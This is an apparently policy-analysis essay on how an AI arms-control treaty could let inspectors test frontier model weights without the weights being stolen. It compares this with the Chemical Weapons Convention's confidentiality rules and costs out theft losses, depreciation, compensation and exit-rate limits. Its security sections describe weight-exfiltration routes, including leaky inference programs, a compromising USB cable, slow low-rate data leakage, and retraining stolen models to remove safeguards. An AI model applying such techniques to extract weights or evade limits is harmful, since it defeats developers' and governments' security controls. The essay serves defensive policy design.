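A leading model costs between about $500 million and several billion dollars to develop, depending on what one counts. The lower figure covers little more than a large training run, while the higher one includes the experiments the developer used to decide what to train. Someone who steals the finished model benefits from those experiments but doesn't get the record of them, so its fair value lies somewhere in between.

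Development cost is also what the thief saves, which may be more or less than what the owner loses. Anthropic has given one hint of how much it thinks it could lose. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company told investors that it had put off training a new leading model for over a month to strengthen its defences against weight theft, and warned that such measures could slow it down against competitors. Companies have a reason to appear responsible in a prospectus, but a month is a long delay in this industry, and a company that expected to lose little from a theft would probably not have waited.

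### Expected loss per inspection

A simple formula combines likelihood and damage:

Expected loss = p × s × V

Here p is the chance that an inspection leads to a breach, s is the share of the secret's value lost in one breach, and V is the value the secret still has when the breach happens.

The table assumes that p is 1 in 1,000 for every kind of site, since no one has inspected an AI developer under a treaty. It also assumes shares of 5% for a glimpse of a chemical process and 95% for a copied model. The values when new are based on the development costs above, with the chemical process generously valued at the full cost of developing a new drug.

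| | Chemical process | Model, lower value | Model, higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when new | $500 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Share taken by one breach | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Loss if a breach happens | $25 million | $475 million | $4.75 billion |
| Expected loss per inspection | $25,000 | $475,000 | $4.75 million |

If the values and odds are equal, the model's expected loss is 19 times the chemical one, because 95% is 19 times 5%. At the higher value, it is 190 times as large. The chemical company's expected loss of $25,000 is small compared with the $200,000 or more that Sterling Chemicals expected to spend preparing for and completing an inspection. A developer's expected loss could easily exceed the cost of the visit.

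The $25 million figure for a chemical breach is close to the survey's average of $34 million in today's money, which gives the 5% some support, though the survey also covered stolen price lists. For a specialty producer that depends on one unpatented recipe, the share could be close to 100%, and the difference between the two industries would then be how much each secret is worth.

The weakest assumption is that breaches are equally likely in both industries. Inspectors cannot memorise weights, so breaches at chemical plants ought to be more common. But they would have to be much more common for expected losses to match. The odds of a chemical breach would need to be about 1 in 53 to match the lower-value model and about 1 in 5 to match the higher-value one. Anyone who agrees with Kathleen Bailey that spying during inspections is easy might accept 1 in 5, and so conclude that the two industries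 face similar expected losses. Someone who shares OTA's opinion that thieves would rather bribe an employee will think 1 in 5 is far too high.

Small risks also add up. If an AI treaty copied the CWC's limit of two routine inspections a year at a commercial plant, 25 sites could receive 250 inspections in five years. The chance of at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

With a 22% chance of a breach, a chemical company would risk losing part of a process, while a developer would risk losing nearly all of whichever model was on the servers at the time. To keep the five-year risk below 1%, the chance of a breach on each visit would have to be no more than about 1 in 25,000, and a few dozen trial inspections could not show that a procedure was that safe.

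The calculation treats the risk at each visit as independent. In practice, a hidden flaw in a standard piece of inspection equipment might be exploitable at every site, and a spy service would choose when to exploit it. The true risk could then be concentrated in a few visits, which makes the average a poor guide to any one of them.

### One file in many buildings

A visit to a chemical plant exposes only the process used at that plant. DuPont's manual for its Kuan Yin plant, for example, did not describe the older version of the process at Ashtabula. A company with 25 plants may have 25 partly different secrets, and if one is lost, most of the others stay secret.

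Copies of a model are identical, and a developer with many customers needs many copies because no single building has enough chips to serve everyone. The buildings often belong to other companies. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to both Anthropic and Google. *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) lists these commitments from Anthropic's draft prospectus: $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's, $31 billion to Microsoft's, and up to $86 billion more to the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans data centres of its own.

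Developers do not publish where they keep their weights, so we can only infer that many of these sites hold the same file. If they do, the weights are only as safe as the least secure site. A thief who fails at 24 data centres and succeeds at the twenty-fifth has the whole model, so excellent security at the other 24 only delays the theft.

Because copies of a model are identical, inspectors can find out what it can do by testing it in only one place, which the host could choose for its security and prepare thoroughly. This would help the host by reducing the number of risky visits. It helps less with a limit on computing power, because inspectors have to count chips at every large site.

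### How quickly a stolen model goes out of date

The sums so far assume that the model is new when it is stolen. A chemical process may keep its value for decades, but better models soon appear, and some of them are free. This is the best reason to think that a breach at an AI developer would cost much less than the table implies.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far the best of these models lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the leader, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in early 2026, up from the three months it estimated the previous October. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)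 put the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks the models could complete.

Developers also replace their own models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and four successors by the following April, about one every 12 weeks, according to Epoch AI's data. A thief who stole Opus 4 and spent a year building a business on it would then have been selling a model four versions old.

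The formula can take account of this by letting V fall over time. If a model loses half its value every h months, then after t months:

V = V₀ × (½)^(t/h)

If the cost of a breach halves every six months, a breach after three months costs 71% of what it would have cost on the first day. After a year it costs a quarter, and after two years about 6%. The six-month figure is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against how fast methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival could recreate a year-old model with about 35% of the original computing.

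A year's delay would therefore reduce the model loss in the table from $475 million to $119 million, or from $4.75 billion to about $1.2 billion. After the same delay, a breach of a chemical process with a ten-year half-life would still cost $23 million, down from $25 million. The model loss would take about two years to fall to $25 million at the lower value, and nearly four at the higher.

A smooth curve may overstate the value of stolen weights, however. A company that wants a cheap model for its own use gains nothing from a stolen one after three or four months, when it can legally download an equal, and theft also brings legal risk. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

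Yet customers pay a great deal for a lead of a few months. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's revenue over nine months was $33.2 billion, while anyone could download a slightly older equivalent of its models. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 was only three points behind the leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. Some of those customers were paying for reliability or support, which a thief could not steal, but the leaders could not charge what they do if a three-month lead were worth little.

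The published gaps also start from the day a closed model is released. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. An inspector who visits during training or testing could be near a model months before its release, and a copy stolen then would give the thief a lead of more than 93 days.

### Training on a rival's answers

A competitor may not need the weights if it can learn enough through distillation, which means training its own model on the better model's answers. The competitor needs only an account, or thousands if the developer tries to block it.

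There is limited evidence on how well a company can learn from a rival model's outputs. If this worked perfectly, stealing the model would hardly be worth the trouble. Anthropic said that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments of its own, and so should spend a larger share of its research computing on final training runs. MiniMax's 23% against OpenAI's 10% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12% does not clearly fit it. Excluding MiniMax's video models from its final runs also lowers its share to about 12%, although that is a minimum because the total still includes the experiments for those models. Denain and Wu consider the question open.

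Another Epoch AI essay is more sceptical. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they learn from the leaders has not spared them the cost of finding out what works. Leading developers can also copy smaller ones by studying their models and papers.

A competitor would gain more from stolen weights than from distillation. It could generate as many answers as its computers allowed, and the owner could not cut it off. It could also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which teaches a new model more than the chosen word alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. So distillation reduces the commercial value of a theft, perhaps by a lot for a company that wants only a decent chatbot, but someone who wants the best model still has a reason to steal it.

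### Harm to people other than the owner

The comparisons so far cover only the owner's loss and the thief's saving. A stolen model could also be used to harm third parties, and that harm depends less on how the model ranks against others than on what it can do.

A thief can retrain a stolen model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) raised this concern about open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards on what the models know about hacking and biology. The same concern applies to a stolen model, which is likely to be more capable than an open-weight one.

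A theft would also probably give a longer head start in hacking than in general ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on hacking tests in October 2026, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI safety institute, whose analysis Semafor reported in August, put the gap at four to seven months. An attacker with a stolen model could spend those months looking for software flaws before defenders had found and repaired them.

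A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen does not become less useful for that purpose when its developer releases a better one, so a commercial half-life is misleading for this kind of harm. In the formula, V for the harm may stay almost level for years, while the sales value of the same file falls by three quarters in one year.

Governments may want a rival's model for reasons that have little to do with its market value. An intelligence agency that runs a stolen copy can ask it anything without the developer seeing the questions. If the rival's armed forces or ministries use the model, the agency can also look for ways to fool it. The weights let it calculate how a small change to the input would alter the model's answer, and so search systematically for text or images that produce a wrong one, whereas an outsider can only try inputs and see the results. These weaknesses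 stay useful for as long as the rival uses the model, which in a government department could be long after the developer has moved on to newer models.

Some chemical secrets have this wider importance too, such as the rocket propellant formulations that Ray McGuire's colleagues partly identified. A good route to a precursor might also interest someone planning to make a weapon. But most secrets at a commercial plant concern the cost of making something legal, and nobody's life is endangered if the method for a whiter pigment or a better yield leaks.

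Even counting wider harms, the shelf-life argument still holds in some cases. Once anyone can download an open-weight model that is just as dangerous, a stolen copy adds little to what criminals can already do. On current evidence, open-weight models take about half a year to catch up in hacking. A theft also does little extra harm if the model is too weak to help with a serious attack, or if the government that steals it already has one as good. The extra danger to the public is therefore greatest when the model is new and well ahead of anything freely available.

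That window depends on how quickly other developers catch up, and an AI treaty might slow them down. A limit on the computing power used for training would delay the next generation of both open and closed models. Governments worried enough to send inspectors might also restrict the release of powerful open weights. Either measure would keep a stolen model among the most capable for longer. The gaps of three to seven months come from a period of fast, largely unrestricted competition. If a treaty ended that competition, the weights its inspectors examined could stay valuable for years.

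## The CWC's confidentiality rules applied to a file of weights

The CWC's negotiators expected inspectors to come across trade secrets, so they included an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* in the treaty. Its 23 paragraphs cover the OPCW's records, its staff, the conduct of inspections and what happens after a breach. A much longer confidentiality policy, which the OPCW (2017) has amended several times, sets out detailed procedures for applying the annex.

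An AI treaty could borrow most of the CWC's rules that limit what inspectors see and take away, though some would need changes. The rules for dealing with a breach would be much less useful, because they depend on somebody noticing the breach, proving who was responsible and finding a government willing to act.

### When the secret is also the evidence

Under the Annex, information is confidential if the member state that supplied it says so. A government could therefore protect a developer's weights without having to prove their value. The OPCW's definition of information is also broad enough to include data on electronic media and dust on an inspector's clothes.

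The OPCW sorts confidential information into three grades. The highest, "highly protected", covers information whose release would seriously damage national security or a company's commercial secrecy. Its policy gives process flow diagrams and the settings of a manufacturing process as examples. Weights would belong in the same grade. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state that supplied the information sets an end date.

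The rules also give a secret less protection if it is relevant to compliance. Inspectors must not look for, record or retain confidential information that is irrelevant to the treaty, and they must accept a host's refusal to show it. But if they still maintain after full consultation that something is relevant to compliance, the host cannot object to their including it in their preliminary findings.

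A secret catalyst is normally irrelevant to checking compliance with the CWC, so it gets the stronger protection. Model weights would get the same protection under an AI treaty that limited only computing power, but not under one that limited model capabilities. A treaty limiting capabilities would have to let inspectors test the weights but forbid them to take a copy, even though the weights would be relevant to compliance.

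### Putting a number on "the minimum necessary"

The OPCW may require "only the minimum amount of information and data necessary" for its work, and it must minimize the confidential information that leaves a site. The OPCW Annex does not define the minimum, but this may not matter much for chemical plants. Process know-how comes in pieces, so a host can argue about each one, and if it loses an argument, it gives away only one more piece. For example, inspectors may need to know how much raw material arrived, but not who supplied it.

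A model only works with nearly all its weights in place, so an inspectorate that wanted to test one in its own laboratory could argue that it needed the whole file. On that reading, "the minimum necessary" would include everything the developer was trying to protect.

An AI treaty could avoid this argument by setting an exit limit, which is a cap on how much data can leave a protected computer or room in a given time. Suppose inspectors could take away 1 megabyte per visit. That is enough for about 150,000 words of plain text, far more than an inspection report needs. For a model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each:

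500 GB ÷ 1 MB = 500,000 visits

At two visits a year, copying the model would take 250,000 years. The same limit on what inspectors can take out would do almost nothing to protect training methods. The formula for the Muon optimizer takes up less than a hundred bytes, so an inspector could carry out a developer's most valuable method in one line of notes.

The exit limit could go in the facility agreement, which sets the terms of inspection for a particular site. Under the Annex, these agreements must cover which areas inspectors can enter, how the site stores confidential information, and how inspectors use records, samples, instruments and continuous monitoring equipment. A limit in megabytes would be a small addition, and it would give both sides something to measure instead of leaving them to argue about what is "necessary".

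The OPCW routinely gives all member states the declarations that other members submit, along with general reports on inspection results. A state can classify this information, but it cannot stop the OPCW from sharing it. A sensible AI treaty would not include weights in declarations, but it might require figures on computing power or model size, from which rivals could work out part of a training method.

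### Locked cabinets, numbered copies and code names

When inspectors need a document only while they are at a plant, the Annex lets the plant keep it under lock and key for them. The OPCW policy extends this to most highly protected information. This is the best precedent in the CWC for handling weights, because inspectors can use the information without ever taking it away.

A locked cabinet protects paper because a thief has to open it, and the missing papers may be noticed. Weights in a locked room are still exposed if the computer is connected to a network, and copying them leaves the original file in place. A storage rule for weights would therefore have to cover every cable, radio link and storage device as well as the door. Under the OPCW's confidentiality policy, storage at an inspected site should, as far as practicable, meet the organisation's own minimum standards. An AI treaty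 would need to set a much higher standard for a leading model than an international office uses for its files.

OPCW staff may see confidential information only if their jobs require it. The OPCW records each access, audits the use of computer files and keeps a register of who regularly handles information about each country. These rules would suit weights well. Few inspectors would need to open the file, since they could test a model by sending it questions and reading the answers. Technicians who maintain the computers might have more access than the inspectors, so the rules would have to cover them too.

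The policy is equally strict about photocopying. Before anyone copies a highly protected document, a senior colleague must give recorded consent. Each copy gets a number, and surplus copies go back to a clerk for filing or destruction. An AI treaty could require similar consent each time somebody loads a model onto a machine used for inspections, because a visit would need only a few such loads. It could not require consent for each load on a developer's ordinary servers, which routinely copy the weights from storage into memory. A consent rule also would not stop a spy from copying the weights without permission.

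The OPCW also stores information under codes as far as possible, without naming the plant it came from. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be the most effective protection inside a multinational organisation, where access is hard to limit. A reactor temperature is of little use to a rival who doesn't know which plant or product it belongs to. But a stolen model works just as well without its name, and the thief could probably identify it by prompting it for a few minutes.

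### What inspectors promise

OPCW staff must never disclose confidential information to unauthorised people, even after they leave. They also sign individual secrecy agreements, but these expire five years after their employment ends.

Five years is a short time for some chemical secrets. DuPont's chloride process was about 60 years old when Pangang paid for it. But five years may be more than enough to protect the commercial value of weights. If a model loses half its value every six months, it keeps less than 0.1% after five years, so a model worth $5 billion when new would be worth about $5 million. A model that could help someone make a weapon might stay dangerous for longer.

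The length of an inspector's secrecy agreement matters less than what it can prevent. The agreement may discourage an honest former inspector from talking, which helps protect training methods. But nobody can pass on a model in conversation. An inspector who copied the weights would have broken the agreement on the day of the visit, and would probably never have intended to keep it.

The ban on recording irrelevant information is reasonable for someone with a notebook, but an electronic device may record data without its user knowing.

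Governments have some say over who inspects them. The OPCW must tell a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about it. According to OTA, a state can also reject an inspector at any time, though the rejection takes 30 days to take effect so that states can't use it to delay an inspection. These rules would carry over to AI easily, except that there may be far fewer qualified inspectors. If the United States rejected everyone with links to Chinese laboratories and China rejected everyone with links to American ones, the inspectorate might struggle to find qualified people.

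### What may leave the building

During an inspection, states may take "such measures as they deem necessary to protect confidentiality", provided they still demonstrate compliance (paragraph 13 in the text of this part on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). This provision is the basis for the shrouds and restricted instruments that chemical plants use. Its wording is not specific to chemistry, so an AI developer could rely on it to insist that all testing take place on its own premises.

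The OPCW policy adds that nothing a state regards as confidential may leave the site without its consent unless the state has received a copy. To enforce this, a host can ask inspectors to clean their equipment, change their clothes or leave personal belongings outside. It can keep a detachable part that has picked up confidential information, or send an instrument to the OPCW under joint seal for decontamination. It can keep the whole instrument only after exploring all the other options.

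When the secret is a file of weights, the host should normally keep the inspectors' equipment. A host can wash a sampling bottle and test it for residue, but it's much harder to be sure that a laptop contains no hidden memory. The inspectorate would have to budget for leaving behind every device that had been near the weights. The policy says a host must not abuse these procedures and must respect the immunity the treaty gives inspectors' equipment. An AI treaty would have to make an explicit exception to that immunity, or a spy could invoke it to carry a drive out of the building.

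The inspectors' report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, the OPCW rewrites these in a less sensitive form before sending them outside its secretariat and the inspected state. This rule works well for AI because a list of test results contains none of the weights. The results may still need protecting, since thieves who read that a model is unusually good at finding software flaws would know which one to steal.

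### Investigating a copy that nobody noticed

Under the last part of the Annex, the Director-General, who heads the OPCW, must investigate if there is enough evidence that someone has broken the confidentiality rules, or if a member state alleges a breach. Under the OPCW policy, an allegation should, if possible, give the time and place of the breach and the nature of the information. A state often could not do this for stolen weights, because the developer might not know that anyone had copied them.

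The policy's definition of a "violation" would help, because it includes any failure to follow the procedures that creates a clear risk of disclosure, whether or not anything leaked. Investigators could therefore act on an unapproved device or a gap in an access log without proving that somebody had copied the file. An AI treaty could make such failures the usual reason for starting an investigation.

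The investigation process would also need to be faster. Under the policy, an investigation that is unfinished after three months requires a progress report. By contrast, LLaMA was running on a phone ten days after the download link appeared on 4chan. The Director-General can propose urgent steps during an investigation, such as suspending a suspect, but these would not stop people from sharing the file.

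The OPCW's investigators can examine the organisation's records, interview staff in confidence and ask governments for evidence. They may not use coercion, and the policy gives them no power to search a foreign ministry's computers. If an inspector copied the weights for an intelligence agency, the investigation would depend on help from the government that ordered the theft.

Even a successful investigation may lead to only a mild punishment. The Director-General can discipline serving staff under the staff rules. For former staff, the penalties are a written reprimand, a ban on working for the OPCW again, and the loss of benefits such as money in its savings scheme. These might worry someone who hopes to return, but they are unlikely to deter an inspector whom an AI developer has offered a job at several times the salary, or one whose government is paying for the theft.

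### Taking away an inspector's immunity

Inspectors have legal immunity for their official work, so that a government cannot threaten them with prosecution for reporting a violation. The Director-General can waive this immunity after a serious breach, but the policy requires evidence that a particular person was responsible and that damage resulted. The inspector may be able to appeal.

OTA pointed out that a waiver of immunity achieves little unless the government of the country where the inspector is can and will prosecute. An inspector who has gone home to a country that wanted the secret has little reason to fear prosecution. Under the policy, member states are to take legal action only "to the extent possible", which lets a reluctant government do nothing.

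OTA suggested requiring every member to prosecute or extradite inspectors who leak secrets, but warned that a government cheating on the treaty could then use false accusations of spying to intimidate honest inspectors. The danger might be greater with weights, because the host controls the computer logs and could alter them to incriminate an inspector, who would find it very hard to prove that he had not copied a file.

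An extradition rule would help against an inspector who stole for money. It would probably fail against a powerful state that had planned the theft, because that state could refuse to hand over its agent and might well consider the model worth the diplomatic damage.

The U.S. Senate (1997) tried to pressure the OPCW when it approved the treaty. If a leak by OPCW staff harms an American company, the President must tell Congress, and the Director-General then has 270 days to waive the culprit's immunity. Otherwise the United States withholds half its annual dues until the waiver is granted or the company is satisfied. The Senate also capped those dues at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, so the United States could withhold at most $12.5 million in 1997. Losing that much might have mattered to the OPCW, but not to a government that had just obtained a model worth billions.

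### A commission that cannot order anyone to pay

The Annex also sets up a commission to settle disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. It has 20 members, four from each of the treaty's five regions, and it tries mediation first. If mediation fails, it writes a report with recommendations that do not bind the parties. It can make a binding decision only if two states in dispute agree to this when they refer the case.

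A company cannot bring a case itself, so a developer would have to persuade its government to bring one. Mediation may work for a careless leak of chemical data, where both sides want the inspections to continue. But no settlement could recover a model already on another government's computers, and that government would be unlikely to agree to a binding ruling.

The Annex says that the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for breaches by its staff. This protects the organisation from a lawsuit it could not afford, but leaves the company to bear the loss. The negotiators knew this was a problem. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (June 1995) noted that nobody had made a further proposal on compensation and recommended more study. The 2017 version of the OPCW's policy still contains no compensation scheme and leaves any arrangements to member states.

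### What the United States added

Congress passed a law in 1998 that filled some of these gaps for American companies. It applies only to the chemical treaty, so protecting weights would require a new law, but it shows how much a government can do on its own.

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, 1998) sets out the inspection rules. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, but staff from the environmental and workplace-safety regulators may not, so the company does not face a regulatory inspection at the same time. The President must give great weight to any risk to national security or the country's "economic well-being" when deciding whether to reject an inspector, and no court can review the decision. Inspectors may not see research, pricing or patent data unless the treaty requires it.

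These rules would all be useful at an AI laboratory, though an FBI agent would need technical help to recognise a suspicious device. The exclusion of research data would protect training notes better than weights, because a treaty might well require inspectors to test the weights.

The US President can also refuse an inspection if it might threaten national security. Refusing would protect weights completely, but it could defeat the treaty. Governments increasingly regard leading models as security assets, so a president could use the exception to refuse almost any visit to a frontier developer. China could adopt the same exception, and neither country would then have much reason to trust the other's declarations.

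The US Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* exempts companies' confidential business information from freedom-of-information requests. Current and former US government employees who obtained such information through their jobs and deliberately leak it face up to five years in prison. The same penalty applies to OPCW staff, although a prosecutor would still have to deal with their immunity. The same section requires the government to disclose the information whenever it decides that doing so is in the national interest, usually after giving the company 30 days' notice and a chance to object. A law on AI inspections should exempt weights from this requirement, because disclosure could not be reversed.

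The most ambitious part of the law concerns compensation. In 1993, OTA described a legal debate over whether a theft by an international inspector would count as an act of the US government. Congress settled it in the companies' favour. Under the U.S. Code, a company can sue the United States for secrets that OPCW staff divulge or take, and the government cannot claim immunity. The company must first give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy and other means. The section does not cap the award.

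The company must present enough evidence to show that its information leaked because of something an OPCW official did or failed to do. The government then has to disprove the claim. The court considers the value, significance and availability of the information, and whether similar technology appeared elsewhere "a reasonable time after the inspection".

That last test makes sense for chemicals, because the timing is suspicious if a rival starts selling a copy of a product soon after inspectors visit the plant that invented it. It would not work for models, because open-weight models already match the leaders within about three to five months. An equally good rival would probably appear soon after any inspection, even if nobody had stolen anything. A court that accepted this as proof would make the government compensate developers for ordinary competition. But if the court required more,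 a developer whose stolen model was running secretly in another country would have no evidence to offer.

The law also lets an American company sue a foreign person or business for acquiring or using property as a result of an inspector's wrongdoing. If a court has held the United States liable, the government must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the foreign inspector responsible and on any foreign person or business that knowingly helped or encouraged the leak. Those sanctioned lose access to American arms, controlled technology and bank loans, and the President must take steps to block their assets in the United States. A foreign government that knowingly took part faces at least five years of sanctions, which the President can waive for reasons of national security. The law bars people who trade in stolen business information, and their spouses and young children, from entering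 the country.

Sanctions like these could ruin an ordinary chemical company that sells to Americans, but they would do less to a rival power that already cannot buy American weapons or the best AI chips. The sanctions also depend on the United States losing a lawsuit, so a theft that nobody discovers would not trigger them.

### Who could pay for a lost model

On the figures used earlier, a breach of a new leading model could cost between $475 million and $4.75 billion. An AI inspectorate the size of the OPCW could not pay that. OTA expected the United States to contribute about a quarter of the OPCW's budget, so the Senate's $25 million cap implies a total budget of roughly $100 million a year. Even the lower loss would equal nearly five years of that budget.

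OTA described an international trust fund that would spread the cost. The host government would settle a company's claim, and the fund would repay the government most of the money. Every member would then have a financial reason to make sure inspectors kept secrets. But if the United States provided a quarter of the fund's money, it would contribute more than $1 billion towards compensation for a $4.75 billion theft from one of its own companies. A small country with no AI industry might also refuse to insure the world's richest technology companies.

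Developers could set up an insurance pool of their own, as OTA suggested for chemical companies. Suppose there are 25 sites with two visits each a year, and one visit in 1,000 leads to a breach:

50 visits × $4.75 million expected loss per visit = $237.5 million a year

For the lower-value model, the figure is about $24 million. Large developers could afford either amount, but at those rates the pool would need 20 years to save enough for a single claim, and a breach could happen in the first year. A government or a group of large insurers would have to guarantee the difference. Insurers prefer many small, unrelated risks, which a pool of chemical plants might offer. A few AI developers would be much harder to insure if their weights were all exposed to the same flaw in the same inspection equipment.

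A bond would aim to deter the theft as well as pay for it. Each state that sent inspectors could deposit money with a neutral body and lose it if one of them stole a model on its behalf. For the bond to make theft unprofitable, it would have to satisfy:

Bond ≥ value to the thief ÷ chance of proving who did it

If the model is worth $4.75 billion to the thief and the chance of proving the theft is one in ten, the bond has to be at least $47.5 billion. For a chemical secret worth $25 million, a bond of $250 million would be enough. Other penalties, such as sanctions or the collapse of the treaty, would reduce the amount needed. But a government that wanted the model for military reasons might be willing to lose almost any sum.

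States could also accept liability directly. American law already allows the Attorney General to sue a foreign country that refuses to reimburse the United States for the actions of an inspector who was its national and acted on its orders. Collecting the money might be harder than winning the case. The prosecution of Pangang, which involved state-owned companies rather than a state, lasted more than 14 years and ended without a conviction.

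Congress's arrangement is probably the most practical: the inspected company's own government compensates it, then tries to recover the money. A government that spends trillions of dollars a year can afford $4.75 billion, and it has a reason to pay because it agreed to the inspections. Weights would require a different standard of proof. The government might pay a fixed sum whenever inspectors broke a rule that exposed the file, even if nobody could prove it had been copied. That could make companies more willing to accept inspections, but it would not compensate people harmed by someone using the stolen model or restore any military advantage the government had lost.

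### Which rules fit

| Rule | Does it fit weights? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| The state decides what is confidential | As written | It can put weights in the top grade |
| Access only for those who need it, with records | As written | Few people need to handle the file |
| Reports contain only compliance facts | As written | Test results contain none of the weights |
| The state can reject inspectors (US law adds an FBI escort) | As written | Qualified inspectors may be scarce |
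| Stronger protection for irrelevant secrets | With changes | Extend it to weights even when they are the evidence |
| Minimum necessary information | With changes | Set an exit limit in megabytes |
| Documents locked up at the site | With changes | Control networks and devices as well as doors |
| Consent for each copy | With changes | Apply it to loading a model for inspection |
| Host keeps equipment as a last resort | With changes | Make it the normal practice |
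| Secrecy agreement for five years after leaving | With changes | Long enough commercially, but dangerous models may need longer |
| Investigation | With changes | Start when someone breaks a procedure, and act within days |
| US compensation for companies | With changes | Do not treat a rival's similar model as evidence of theft |
| Storage without the site's name | Fails | The file works without a label |
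| Discipline and waiver of immunity | Fails against a state | The thief's government can protect the thief |
| Disputes commission | Fails | It cannot recover a copy, and its reports are not binding |
| No liability for the OPCW | Fails | The owner bears a loss that could run into billions |
| US sanctions | Fails against a determined rival power | They depend on discovering the theft and may cost less than the model is worth |

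## Inspecting weights without letting the file leave: company safeguards and treaty proposals

Most of the CWC's remedies take effect after a breach, when it may be too late to recover a stolen model. An AI treaty would therefore have to prevent anyone from copying the weights while still letting inspectors test them. Developers already face part of this problem, because their own researchers use the weights every day and any of them might steal the file.

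### How developers guard weights from their own staff

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 specialists in security and AI about how to protect weights. Its report lists 38 ways to steal them, a list RAND later extended to training methods, and sorts defences into five levels according to the attackers they should keep out.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One measure that protects the weights |
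|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Record who opens the file |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Keep weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal groups and the company's own staff | Let nobody read the weights directly |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Use hardware to limit how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cut the weights off from all outside networks, except when serving customers |

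Level 3 is the first with protections against a company's own staff. At this level, researchers never open the weights file. They use a program that takes an input, runs the model and returns the result. RAND warns that such a program can still leak the weights. Someone could copy the whole model by repeatedly running a seemingly harmless program that returns one weight on request.

The experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company drastically cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Limits on outgoing data caused "heated debate". Supporters thought the limits would be very effective and barely affect legitimate work, while opponents disputed both claims. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5.

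Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied some of these ideas when it released Claude Opus 4. ("Level 3" refers to Anthropic's own standard, not RAND's.) Employees who needed the weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expired automatically.

Anthropic also began limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. It described these limits as preliminary and experimental, and planned to tighten them until a thief would struggle to remove a whole model before anyone noticed. Setting them up was also useful because staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. The company has since strengthened its defences, which caused the month-long training delay it described to investors.

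### An inspector is a new kind of insider

Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards to stop criminals, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, meaning employees without access to the systems that process weights. It left out insiders who do have that access and insiders working for a foreign state, and a treaty inspector could be both kinds of insider.

A company chooses its employees, watches them for years and can fire them, but a foreign government or an international body would choose the inspectors. They would arrive for a few days with legal immunity and a good reason to ask how the security system works. They might also bring equipment, whereas RAND's level 4 bans devices near the machines that store weights. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer, and a case of specialised test equipment would be much harder to check than a cable.

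On the other hand, inspectors need less access than researchers, who have to adjust the model. An inspector may need only the results of a test. The host can also escort inspectors everywhere, which no company could do with its whole staff.

The risk an inspector adds depends on who can already get near the weights. A critical essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic sends protected weights to many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, sets Anthropic's safety and security standards.) It infers this partly from the number of regions where Amazon offers Claude. If the essay is right, many people outside Anthropic already work near machines that hold the weights, so one closely watched inspector would add less risk there than at a developer that kept its model in a single building.

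### How far a limit on outgoing data helps

With the exit limit of 1 MB per visit suggested earlier, copying a 500 GB model would take 500,000 visits. A thief who compressed the file to a tenth of that size would still need 50,000.

The same limit would prevent distillation. One megabyte holds about 500 answers of 300 words each, while Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.

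A commercial service cannot set its limit nearly so low, because it has to answer its customers. Suppose a service normally sends out 1,000 GB a day and its limit is twice that, to allow for busy periods. A thief could use the spare capacity to remove the 500 GB file in 12 hours. Somebody might notice traffic doubling, but a more patient thief could add just 1% to the normal flow:

500 GB ÷ 10 GB a day = 50 days

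If a model loses half its value every six months, it would still have more than 80% of its value by then. Exit limits therefore protect better against inspectors than against ordinary hackers, because an inspection can end with a short report, while a commercial service has to keep sending output to its users.

A treaty might also restrict data flows to limit large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, say, 128 and allowing very little data to pass between each group and the outside. The chips could still run models that answer questions in text, but they could not usefully join a large training run spread across many groups. The restriction would also slow anyone trying to remove the weights.

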